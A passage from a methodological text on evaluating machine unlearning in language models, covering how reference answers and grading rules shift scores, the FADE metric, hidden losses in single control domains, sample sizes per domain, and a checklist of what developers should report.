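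The choice of reference answer can matter just as much. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Forget quality, which TOFU calculates from paraphrased answers, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where zero is best. When calculated from the original answers, the unlearned model's score was −31.05, and in the paper's examples the model still gave those answers word for word.

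They propose a score called FADE that needs no reference answers. It takes 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from a model that never saw the data, then measures how much less probable each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = average of log(p_never / p_unlearned) over the never-trained model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned / p_never) over the unlearned model's answers

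A FADE score of zero means that two models behave identically. Models trained without the data on three different seeds provide a realistic baseline, and none of the five unlearning methods came close to it on TOFU. In an image generator, one method hid Monet's style from a classifier 99% of the time, but FADE rose from 84 to 335. The score between two models that had never seen the style was 0.27.

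FADE is a demanding test of whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, which matters for privacy. It is a poor test of whether the model is dangerous, because an unlearned model that answers every dangerous question with "the the the" has a high FADE but reveals no dangerous information. FADE also requires a model trained without the data, which developers rarely have when the knowledge was learned in the original training.

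The grading method can also change the score. Singh loosened only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's output, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.232 to 0.566. On a test of hazardous capabilities, the stricter rule would have made the model look much safer.

### Severe losses in one domain

An average over control tasks can hide a severe loss in one of them. In Yuan's experiment, which involved preference training rather than removal, accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting facts from documents, 3.52 on structured commands and 30.16 on sorting requests into five categories. If the sorting task were one of 20 control tasks and the others were unharmed, the average loss would be 1.5 points, well within a margin of 3 points.

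Damage usually seems to affect some skills more than others. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), predictions based on how random damage affected a model's performance on each task had 44% to 46% less error than predictions that assumed a uniform decline. If the same is true of unlearning, evaluators could randomly damage a copy of the model to find its most fragile skills, then test those skills with more questions.

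Each important domain therefore needs its own margin and enough questions to test it. With a margin of 0.05, about 250 questions give an 80% chance of passing one domain if 10% of results change and there is no true loss. A model that must pass eleven tests needs a 98% chance of passing each, which takes about 550 questions per domain.

Using a hierarchical model to reduce the number of test questions is risky here. Suppose one domain has a measured loss of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and losses across domains have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The model would reduce the estimate for that domain to 0.07. That would be sensible if the large loss were mostly noise, but 0.20 is four standard errors from zero, and the test is meant to find real collapses.

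### What to report

- **Scores:** accuracy before and after removal on the hazardous test and on each control domain, with the number of questions and of related groups.
- **Limits:** the limit on remaining accuracy and the margin for each domain, with the reasons for them and evidence that they came before the results.
- **Bounds:** the one-sided 95% upper bound on remaining accuracy and on each loss, with standard errors that allow for related questions.
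- **Changes:** the share of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Question-level results should be public for the control tests and available to trusted evaluators for the hazardous ones.
- **Elicitation:** the highest hazardous accuracy found with rewording, repeated attempts and further training, and how hard the evaluators tried.
- **Selection:** how many models and settings the developer tried, and whether the final test used new questions.
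- **Seeds:** the number of original models and of unlearning runs on each, if the claim is about a method.
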